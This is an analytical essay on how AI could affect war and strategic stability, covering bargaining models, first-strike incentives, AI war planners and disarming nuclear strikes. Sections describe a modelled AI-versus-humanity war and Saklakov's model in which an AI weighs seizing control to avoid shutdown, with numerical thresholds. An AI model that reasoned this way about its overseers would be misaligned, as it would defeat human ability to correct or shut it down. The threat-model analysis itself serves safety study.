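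Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state would also struggle to tell when its rival was close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. Each side would watch the other anxiously for signs of a breakthrough, and a misreading could start a war. He also thinks the analogy with mutual assured destruction is backwards, because a second-strike capability meant neither nuclear power had to strike early, while mutual sabotage works only if states are ready to strike before the danger has arrived.

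Delaney replies to some of these points. Large AI computing sites are few enough to be tempting targets, and attackers could begin with hacking and minor sabotage, then escalate to assassinations or missile strikes. The early steps would show where the attacker's limits lay and leave time to negotiate. Vague limits can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, but the uncertainty still discourages incursions. These are fair points, but a threat that depends on gradual escalation is weakest against a fast breakthrough, which is when the lagging state has most to fear.

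To estimate how likely the system is to work, Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the argument into three claims.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China attacks US AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% |
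| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the system slows AI development. It also gives a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war. These are one researcher's judgements, and the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate, for example. But even on an account that takes the threat of sabotage seriously, the threat could cause a war as well as prevent one.

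Mazarr would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence on rivals' progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and broad protection against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rivals' new weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

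### What leaders believe about AI

A state decides whether to attack based on what it expects AI to do. In his chapter, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI is or what it would actually achieve. In the two-period example, A should keep the peace if its later chance of winning is 45%. If its planner wrongly forecasts 35%, A attacks in the first period, so no one can test the forecast.

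Leaders could also underestimate the shift, or see no reason to stop it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, and that it would then steal what it can and apply the technology more effectively. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The leading state could also favor a preventive attack to keep its rivals from catching up.

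Other contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because companies and governments cut corners on safety when they compete. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty but also leave less time to correct a false alarm.

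Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on AI development into three approaches. Each changes a different part of A's calculation in the two-period example, where A expects 1.6 from war and at most 1.4 from peace.

| Approach | What it changes | Change needed to prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | A's chance of winning now | From 90% to 80% |
| Threaten and respond | A's cost of war | From 0.2 to 0.4 |
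| Reassure and reward | A's share of the second prize | From 0.4 to 0.6 |

Protecting means hiding, strengthening, or defending AI facilities, and building spares. Preempting means destroying the attacker's weapons first, which could easily start the war it was meant to avoid. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains undefended. Protection also deters less well when attacks are cheap, because a cyberattack that costs almost nothing may be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

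Threats of retaliation cost less in advance but must be believable. A nuclear threat might deter a missile attack on US data centres, but few would expect nuclear retaliation for a damaged cable. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might accept equal damage to both sides. A state that expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, so Mueller recommends investing in ways to trace attacks.

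Reassurance means making peace look better to the lagging state, for example by sharing technology or being more open about AI projects. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected to lose the AI race decisively. A leading state could leave its AI facilities exposed to show that it would suffer if it abused its power, but then it could not protect them. Mueller's least demanding suggestion is that the leading state not exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, though AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate when looking for investors.

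### War between AI systems and humanity

The AI systems in Goldstein's version of the bargaining model fight humans to pursue their own goals, which conflict with people's. They can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. They might not need a state, since they could fight a civil war inside an existing one. Goldstein leaves out far stronger systems because a side that can win while losing almost nothing has little reason to bargain.

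Such a war would have no precedent, and the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. Scores on AI tests cannot be converted into odds of victory. AI systems and humans might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may not take its threats seriously.

Shifts in power are another danger. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and systems that improve themselves could advance faster still. Humans might therefore attack while they could still win, and the AI systems, expecting this, might strike first. Goldstein's claim that greater capability would improve the odds of victory is plausible, but it is in some tension with his point that no one knows how to convert capability into odds. The direction of the shift is easier to predict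 than its size, and Powell's condition depends on the size.

Many possible compromises would also change the balance of power. If AI systems accepted an off switch, humans could use it to win any later dispute. If humans let the systems improve themselves, the systems would become harder to resist. Either side could make a partial concession, but it would have to consider what the other could demand next.

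If a war did begin, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore prefers limited war only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to choose the same.

Human enemies often settle on limits that both recognise, such as a border, a coastline or a ban on poison gas. These work partly because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory, and gas would not harm them. Humans would then have little to offer AI systems in return for sparing human cities, and attacks on data centres in those cities could kill many people.

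Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a clear separation between civilian and military AI. He also suggests giving AI systems territory, property rights or a role in democratic politics, so that they have more to lose from war. Some of these remedies conflict. Property and territory would give AI systems a stake in peace, but also resources to fight with. Goldstein would also like AI systems to differ enough that they find it hard to act together against humans, but this would make it hard for them to reach a peace agreement that bound them all.

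## When striking first improves the odds

A first-strike advantage can rule out peace even when neither side expects the balance of power to change. In the running example, each state wins 60% of the time when it attacks first and 40% of the time when the other does. Suppose new weapons raise the first figure to 75% and cut the second to 25% (p_f = 0.75, p_s = 0.25). After subtracting the 0.2 cost of war, a surprise attack is worth 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 to either state, so each wants at least 55% of the stake. The first-strike advantage (0.5) exceeds the two sides' combined costs (0.4), so no split keeps the peace.

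Concessions don't help, because if A gives B 55%, A is left with 45% and gains even more by attacking. Yet both states would still prefer an even split to a war in which they attack at the same moment. A planner that compares peace with such a war will recommend peace, but one that compares it with a successful surprise attack will recommend attacking, and should expect the other side's planner to do the same.

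### Better odds and cheaper attacks

Striking first can also reduce a state's losses without changing its odds of winning. Suppose each state wins half the time whoever starts the war, but the attacker loses only 0.1 and the defender loses 0.2. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so each side wants at least 40%, as in the original example. Reducing the attacker's loss further narrows the range of splits both sides would accept, but can't eliminate it. If the attacker loses only 0.01, each side wants at least 49%, and an even split satisfies both.

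This is why Fearon found a commitment problem when attacking improves the odds but not when the odds are the same whoever attacks. When the odds are the same, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%, so any cost brings their combined demands below the whole stake. When attacking improves the odds, each side bases its demand on its odds as the attacker. If those odds are 75% each, they add up to 150%, and subtracting combined costs of 40% of the stake still leaves demands for 110% of it.

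A first-strike advantage is more dangerous when attackers lose less by attacking. If the loss from attacking falls from 0.2 to 0.1, any advantage over 0.2 rules out a deal, whereas before it had to exceed 0.4.

A first-strike advantage too small to rule out every deal can still leave little room for error. If the advantage is 0.36, A's share has to be between 48% and 52%. If A overestimates its chance of winning by five percentage points, it will demand 53%, and no split will satisfy both sides. Fearon considers this a more plausible route to war than an advantage so large that it rules out every deal by itself.

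### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could make two sides attack when neither wanted to. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each round of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire first.

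In the version of the paper included in *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) first tried a model that gave each round of suspicion its own probability. He rejected it because each probability would be a separate guess, with nothing to connect one to the next.

The second attempt starts with a single probability, P, that a player attacks without good reason. The cause might be irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Both players know P. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Schelling set h at 0.5, so neither player would attack if it were sure the other would not.

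If P is 0.2 for both players, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If P is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. In general, a player should hold back as long as the other's P is below 1 − h, which is 0.5 here.

The outcome depends on whether P is above or below the limit for each player, and the rounds of suspicion don't change it. If P is below the limit for both players, each sees that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, and the risk of war stays at what P alone produces. If P is above the limit for even one of them, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks as well. Schelling got the same result when the players took turns, with each turn standing for another round of "he thinks I think".

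Schelling's limit also applies to the running example. If the two states split the stake evenly, h equals the first-strike advantage divided by the total cost of war. A should then wait as long as the probability that B attacks regardless is below

1 − (p_f − p_s) / (c_A + c_B).

| First-strike advantage | Value of a surprise attack | A's share in a lasting deal | A should wait if the chance of an unprovoked attack is below |
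|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | exactly 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | none | never |

A first-strike advantage therefore makes peace more vulnerable to distrust well before it rules out peace altogether. When the advantage is 0.3, a deal still exists, but a planner that puts the chance of an unprovoked attack at 30% should strike.

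Powell later argued that reciprocal fear does not drive rational adversaries to war. Fearon likewise thinks that two states that both prefer peace, and would attack only if they expected an attack, could avoid war by talking.

Spirals of fear appear once the players no longer act only on deliberate decisions. Suppose the householder becomes more likely to shoot by mistake as he grows more frightened. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous too, which frightens the householder further. Here fear directly changes the probability of shooting, rather than informing a decision about whether to shoot. Schelling suggests that a committee can behave similarly if more members vote for war as the danger of attack grows, and the result also depends on who turns up.

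How far the spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of attacking by mistake, plus half a percentage point for every point of the other side's chance of attacking. Each side's chance then rises to 2% and stops there. If each side adds 0.9 points instead of half a point, the chances rise to 10%. If each adds 1.2 points, they keep rising until an attack is certain after 16 rounds.

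Calculating players can get into such a spiral through their warning systems. The less evidence a system needs to report an attack, the fewer real attacks it misses, but the more likely it is to mistake a seagull for a bomber. When the danger seems to grow, it makes sense for a state to accept more false alarms. That makes the state more dangerous to its rival, which then has a reason to do the same.

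Both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce. Inspecting a radar station doesn't show how long a commander will wait to be sure. The equivalent in an AI war planner might be a software threshold, which operators could change minutes after an inspection.

Schelling's remedies include paying to improve the rival's warning system and giving up one's own ability to surprise it. Giving up surprise can be in a state's own interest. Suppose one player has a 60% chance of attacking without good reason and the other has a 20% chance, with h still at 0.5. The calmer player will attack if it can achieve surprise. The other player knows this and attacks too, so both get 0. If the calmer player can't achieve surprise, it does better by waiting, which is worth 0.08 to it, and its rival has less to fear.

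An AI war planner that calculated perfectly from reliable information would avoid the version of this problem that nervousness causes. But planners built on language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same briefing can produce different recommendations on different runs. A more alarming briefing may then make the system more likely to recommend an attack, much as fear makes Schelling's householder more likely to shoot.

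### When a costlier war makes conflict more likely

Raising the cost of war reopens the bargaining range in Fearon's model. With a first-strike advantage of 0.5, an even split becomes stable again once war costs each side 0.25. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found that a higher cost can have the opposite effect in a different kind of confrontation.

In their game, two players each hold part of a disputed territory and decide at the same time whether to seize more. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. If both do, neither can back down and they fight. Seizing territory can itself bring harm, such as sanctions, or a benefit, because a leader may gain at home by looking tough. Each player knows the size of this harm or benefit for itself but not for the other.

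Suppose two evenly matched players each start with half the territory, a player that moves alone wins 60% of the time, and war does 0.2 of damage to each side. A player whose territory is seized expects 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from fighting, so it will accept any outcome at least as good as that. If the damage rises to 0.3, it will accept an outcome worth only 0.1, so the other player can take more without a fight.

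The danger that both players will move doesn't offset this temptation. If B moves, A can fight from an equal position, which is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or concede and get 0.2. When the cost rises to 0.3, those figures fall to 0.2 and 0.1. Moving is still better by 0.1, so the higher cost gives A no extra reason to hold back. Both players become more likely to move, which makes war more likely.

The effect reverses when the cost reaches 0.4. At that point the victim is willing to concede everything, so a further rise brings the aggressor no extra territory and only makes a collision worse. In general, for evenly matched players, a higher cost makes conflict more likely when the sum of the cost and the first mover's gain in winning chances (0.1 here) is below 0.5, and less likely when the sum is above 0.5. A larger first-mover advantage also makes conflict more likely when the sum is below 0.5,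 but makes no difference above it.

Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. Khrushchev backed the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States would give way rather than risk a major war. When both sides move, the result can be war, as it was between China and India in 1962. Their forces had been pushing into the same mountain regions for several years, and although neither government wanted a war, neither could easily withdraw.

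The result depends on the victim having time to concede. But Baliga and Sjöström note that when a surprise attack leads straight to war, fear of the other side could drive aggression even if war is very destructive. A planner therefore can't assume that a more frightening threat always deters better. Such a threat may discourage an attack on missile bases but still encourage a rival to occupy an island and wait for the other side to give in.

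Protecting one's own cities or forces has a different effect from making war worse for everyone. A state that would suffer less in a war will concede less, so a rival gains less by seizing its territory. But the rival may now fear that the protected state will try to seize territory itself.

### Planning at machine speed

Faster planning can increase or reduce the first-strike advantage. If preparing an attack takes a week, the other side has a good chance of noticing. Software that cuts the preparation to a few hours makes surprise easier and raises p_f. But the same software could help a defender recognise an attack and move its forces in time, which lowers p_f. Faster planning is most dangerous when it shortens an attacker's preparations more than a defender's response.

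A defender with less time must act on less evidence, and a system that reassesses the situation more often has more chances to be wrong. Suppose each assessment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly recommending an attack. Over a week-long crisis, the chance of at least one such error is just under 2% for a planner that checks every hour and about 64% for one that checks every minute. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Repeated readings of the same data would probably repeat the same mistakes, so the true increase would be smaller. People can reject a bad recommendation, but they have less opportunity to do so if they believe that any delay will lose them the chance to strike first.

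Cyberattacks combine several of these problems. They can be cheap, and many rely on flaws that the victim would repair if it knew about them, so they work best as a surprise. A state that demonstrated such a weapon to strengthen its bargaining position could lose it. Fearon describes Japan facing a similar difficulty before it attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders underestimated Japan's forces, but Japan could have ruined its plan for winning by explaining it to them. An automated search for software flaws could give both sides more of these secret weapons, although it can also help defenders repair their systems first.

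When two fast systems react to each other, a crisis may escalate faster than the people supervising them can respond. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear of "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons causes unintended escalation. Speed alone does not determine whether escalation stops. In the nervous version of Schelling's problem, if each side reacts with 1.2 points to every point from the other, an attack follows after 16 rounds at any speed. Leaders would have more than two weeks to call each other at one round a day, but only 16 seconds at one round a second.

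*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reported some early evidence from a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, where deliberate actions escalated the conflict without anyone intending it. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This combination is worrying because a state that signals resolve by giving its machines more autonomy also removes a chance for someone to stop them. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrent signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

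RAND called the study exploratory, and a single wargame can show that a sequence of events is possible but not how often it would happen. The study also predates today's language models, which can process both diplomatic messages and radar tracks. These models may respond quickly without interpreting such messages correctly in a crisis.

Designers can slow the dangerous steps without slowing everything else. A planner could update its picture of the battlefield every second and still have to wait an hour before recommending an attack on a new class of target. But a large first-strike advantage makes waiting risky, so a state is most likely to remove such a delay when the delay is most needed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* counts the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks but concludes that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike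 capabilities. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither has to match the other's speed.

### Preemption between an AI and its overseers

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applied the logic of preemption to an AI and the people who can shut it down. The AI in this model pursues its own goals, unlike a planner that faithfully serves a government. It earns a reward of 1 in every period it operates. In each period, there is a chance s that people shut it down permanently, unless it has already seized control. A takeover has a one-off cost and always succeeds. If γ is the weight the AI gives to the next period relative to the current one, a takeover pays when its cost is below

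γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − s)).

The first term is the reward the AI earns after a takeover, and the second is the reward it expects if it cooperates. When γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, the terms are 99 and about 50.25, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods of reward to escape the risk. When γ is 0.9 and the chance of shutdown is 10%, it would give up fewer than four.

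If people know that the AI would gain from a takeover, they have a reason to shut it down first, and the AI, expecting this, has a reason to fight. Saklakov concludes that a stable peace is possible only if taking over would leave the AI worse off.

The assumption that a takeover always succeeds matters a great deal. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. In the example with γ at 0.99, even a takeover that sacrifices no reward then has to succeed more than 51% of the time to be worthwhile. If it sacrifices 20 periods of reward, it has to succeed about 71% of the time. Better security could therefore deter a takeover by lowering its chance of success, without changing the AI's goals.

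The fixed chance of shutdown is a more serious problem for the conclusion. If people chose to trust the AI and never shut it down, cooperation would be worth 100 periods of reward and a takeover at most 99, so the AI would have no reason to fight. Even cutting the chance from 1% to 0.1% per period lowers the highest worthwhile cost of a takeover from about 49 to 8. The model has no bargaining stage in which people could offer such a change. They might not want to, since the ability to shut an AI down protects them against many other failures, and the AI might not believe a promise that they could break later. This is a commitment problem to be solved, and it does not make conflict inevitable.

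Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but argues elsewhere that computing an advanced AI's incentives may be infeasible. If people have to guess, they may shut down an AI that would never have attacked, or trust one that will attack. In that case, Schelling's limit fits better than a strict division between AIs that gain from a takeover and AIs that don't.

The model has one AI and one human authority. A government at war is a harder case, because shutting down its planner could leave it exposed to an enemy whose planner is still running.

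### How often wars begin this way

Preemptive wars seem to be rare. In a 1995 article subtitled *Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, the political scientist Dan Reiter identified only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

Even the outbreak of war in 1914 is doubtful as a pure case of first-strike advantage causing war. Fearon points out that Europe's leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in 1914, but had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. They began to worry about losing the first strike only late in the crisis, and attacking first also had political disadvantages. Fearon does think the perceived advantage made the crisis harder to settle, because relatively few hostile steps were enough to commit Germany, Austria and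 Russia to war.

A later study, *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006), estimated that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33%. Reiter's three wars would be about 4% of that total, but the two counts are compatible if most of Lindley's wars were preventive, which they could be. Lindley could not separate the two types because his databases did not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. He counted a war as one or the other when a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it.

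Lindley also found that these attackers had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which suggests they acted more from desperation than from confidence. In related work, he and Ryan Schildkraut found that states that started wars of any kind won 73% of them in the 1800s but only 33% after 1945.

Some restraint may also come from outside the bargaining model. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly after 1945 was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. An AI war planner would share that aversion only if its training or objective included it.

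The low number of preemptive wars is reassuring about the first-strike advantages that states have faced so far, but less so about a capability that appears suddenly. The governments of 1914 had made their peacetime arrangements with existing weapons in mind. An abrupt improvement in cyberattacks or automated planning could raise p_f within months, before states had renegotiated deals based on the old odds.

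## Whether AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible

Between nuclear powers, the largest possible first-strike advantage would come from a disarming strike, which destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. An attacker that leaves the enemy able to retaliate risks losing its own cities. Schelling thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Fearon points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of the wealth.

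A second-strike capability supports restraint even when much else in the bargaining model fails. It doesn't require trust between the two sides, and a rival cannot remove it by growing richer or building better tanks. Nuclear powers still compete in contests of resolve, and Fearon notes that the side with the weaker army can win these if it cares more about the outcome.

How sure of success would an attacker have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the point at which a disarming strike breaks even:

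πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0.

Here π is the chance of success, V is what success gains compared with peace, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is a loss that the attacker bears either way. Rearranging the condition gives π ≥ (D + I) / (D + V).

Suppose A holds half of a stake worth 1, so a successful strike would gain it 0.5. If A would lose 0.2 by striking and another 10 from retaliation if the strike failed, it needs a 97% chance of success to break even. If the stake were ten times as large and the losses stayed the same, success would gain A 5, and a 68% chance would be enough.

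### Hitting everything at once

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an attacker could prevent a rival's second strike: destroy the rival's weapons, cut the links between those weapons and the leaders who would order their use, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

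An attacker would need different methods to disable different weapons. Missile silos stay in one place, but it takes almost a direct hit to destroy one. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find. The attacker has to disable all of them within minutes, because many nuclear powers plan to launch on warning, which means firing back as soon as their sensors detect an attack. Missing a single submarine could be ruinous, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

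If an attacker has the same chance p of destroying each of n targets, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Below 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

To reach 97% against 100 targets, A would need about a 99.97% chance of destroying each one.

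In practice, the results for different targets would be correlated. Suppose A relies on one new tracking method that has a 90% chance of exposing all 100 targets and a 10% chance of exposing none. A would then have a 90% chance of destroying any particular target, and also a 90% chance of destroying all 100. If the chances were independent, A would destroy all 100 only about once in 38,000 attempts. A flaw in a radio that every launcher carries would have a similar effect.

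An AI breakthrough could well be of this kind, because the same software would search for every submarine. The table therefore overstates the protection a state gets from numbers alone, and a state with several different types of weapon is safer than one with many copies of the same type. But a shared method can also fail everywhere at once, so in the other 10% of cases A would face retaliation from all 100 weapons. A's 90% chance of success is still below the 97% it needs.

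### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI can now track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles, when militaries combine it with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space. Bracken compares this to US car insurers' phone apps, which use a customer's recorded speed and routes to identify whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Missile crews have habits too, but unlike the insurers' customers, they don't agree to be tracked.

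*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case, arguing that cost has protected nuclear forces more than physics has. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A state with a large AI lead could then afford enough radar satellites to look for the faint wakes of submarines all over the world. Laser satellites could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow any submarines the satellites found. The radar satellites would also look for mobile launchers.

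Pimpale supports the cost estimate with the financial accounts of two US rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up 49% to 69% of spending. Eliminating all of that spending would make their products only two or three times cheaper, so a tenfold reduction also requires much cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper as well, because much of their price covers engineering and testing. This may be right, but it is a forecast about a whole supply chain.

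AI could also make a disarming strike possible by speeding up scientific discovery. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so that the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. By the time the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, it would face detection methods that its designers might have expected decades after its retirement. One candidate is a superconducting sensor that picks up the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. Such sensors would be easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures, and researchers are using AI to look for suitable materials. AI has already made discoveries in mathematics and physics, but someone would still have to build these sensors in large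 numbers and test them in the ocean.

The ocean is very difficult to search. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and Winter-Levy notes that modern submarines are quiet enough to have collided with each other underwater. Underwater drones also can't easily report what they find. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution on the physical limits to communicating with them at a distance, and reports that the US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years late. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent.

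Some countries' submarines are more exposed than others. American ones sail straight into the open ocean, while British and Chinese ones have to pass through known chokepoints. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz (2026) warned a US commission on China that Beijing could take the lead in fielding new undersea systems, which would be a particular problem for the US Navy in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. American missile submarines don't need to hide there, and the greater worry is for a country like Britain, whose entire nuclear force is at sea.

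Mobile launchers seem more vulnerable, since AI is good at finding patterns in large collections of images. But an attacker also has to hit a launcher before it moves. After 20 minutes, a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker has to keep tracking it while a weapon is in flight, or use many warheads on each launcher. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier research underestimated the difficulty by assuming that crews would operate their launchers badly. Simple changes in how crews operate can keep the launchers safe today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Lalwani's examples include hanging nets over roads and building decoys.

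### Command systems and missile defences

An attacker might not have to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. Pimpale doubts that anyone could simply hack a launch-on-warning system, but thinks AI could find software flaws that an attacker could use to delay a response or make the defender doubt its sensors. Winter-Levy likewise sees cyberattacks mainly as a way to gain time for the rest of the attack.

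The US command system has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. Fearon expects states to respond to better hacking by isolating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. Even a successful attack on the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to pass on launch authority if the leadership stopped responding.

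The attacker's missile defences could intercept warheads that survive a first strike. If ten survive and the defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, at least one would get through about 65% of the time, again assuming the results are independent.

Pimpale's argument about cost matters most here. If a new missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always stay ahead. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage reverses. But the other side can add decoys instead of missiles. If a convincing decoy costs $10,000 and needs its own interceptor, the defender again spends ten dollars for every dollar its opponent spends. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) estimates that a space-based defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, which the United States would have to keep replacing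 as they fell out of orbit. It also estimates that Russia and China could easily adopt highly effective countermeasures.

Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect missile defences could still deliver nuclear weapons by other means, such as smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country along drug-trafficking routes or releasing underwater drones near enemy ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of US missile defences. If submarines did become easy to detect in the oceans, those carrying missiles could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

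### An operation no one can rehearse

Fearon's main objection is that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps that no one can test together. Air traffic systems are also complicated, but their operators can learn from millions of flights, whereas a disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to make it fail. Fearon therefore cannot see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

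This is a serious problem for an AI war planner, because a small error can reverse its decision. In the example where A needs a 97% chance, suppose its planner estimates 98%. The strike then looks worth 0.09 more than peace (0.49 − 0.2 − 0.2). If the true chance is 90%, the strike is actually worth 0.75 less than peace (0.45 − 1 − 0.2). Simulations cannot show which figure is right, because their designers must guess at the enemy's secret countermeasures.

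The defender can also make itself unpredictable. If a commander chooses a launcher's route by tossing a coin in private, an attacker cannot learn the route in advance by studying the commander's habits. The attacker could still see the launcher after it moved, so randomness works best alongside concealment.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). A disarming strike would require sensor fusion, which combines readings from many instruments into one picture of where everything is. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this problem may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one, because it is very complex and some of the information is missing. The defender can make it harder by adding decoys. Geist also expects AI to be very useful for deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications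 of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" with Hendrycks and colleagues' concern that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible.

Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern its hardest cases, and an attacker might face an easier one. But the defender has every reason to create a hard case, and can choose its decoys and movements accordingly.

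Fearon allows one exception, an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, and he offers no countermeasure to it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, describes a less exotic version in which the attacker weakens its rival in steps too small to justify nuclear retaliation, or persuades the rival's leaders not to fire. The post also argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would be too uncertain to be worth the risk.

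### Why vulnerable states may automate more

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely they are to use AI in their own nuclear forces in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in half an hour has more reason to accept unreliable software in exchange for speed.

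Horowitz thinks this may explain why US officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of the nuclear system, while Russia, with weaker conventional forces, has been interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation even more tempting. These examples fit the argument, but Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test it. Authoritarian governments may also want automation because machines would not refuse an order to launch.

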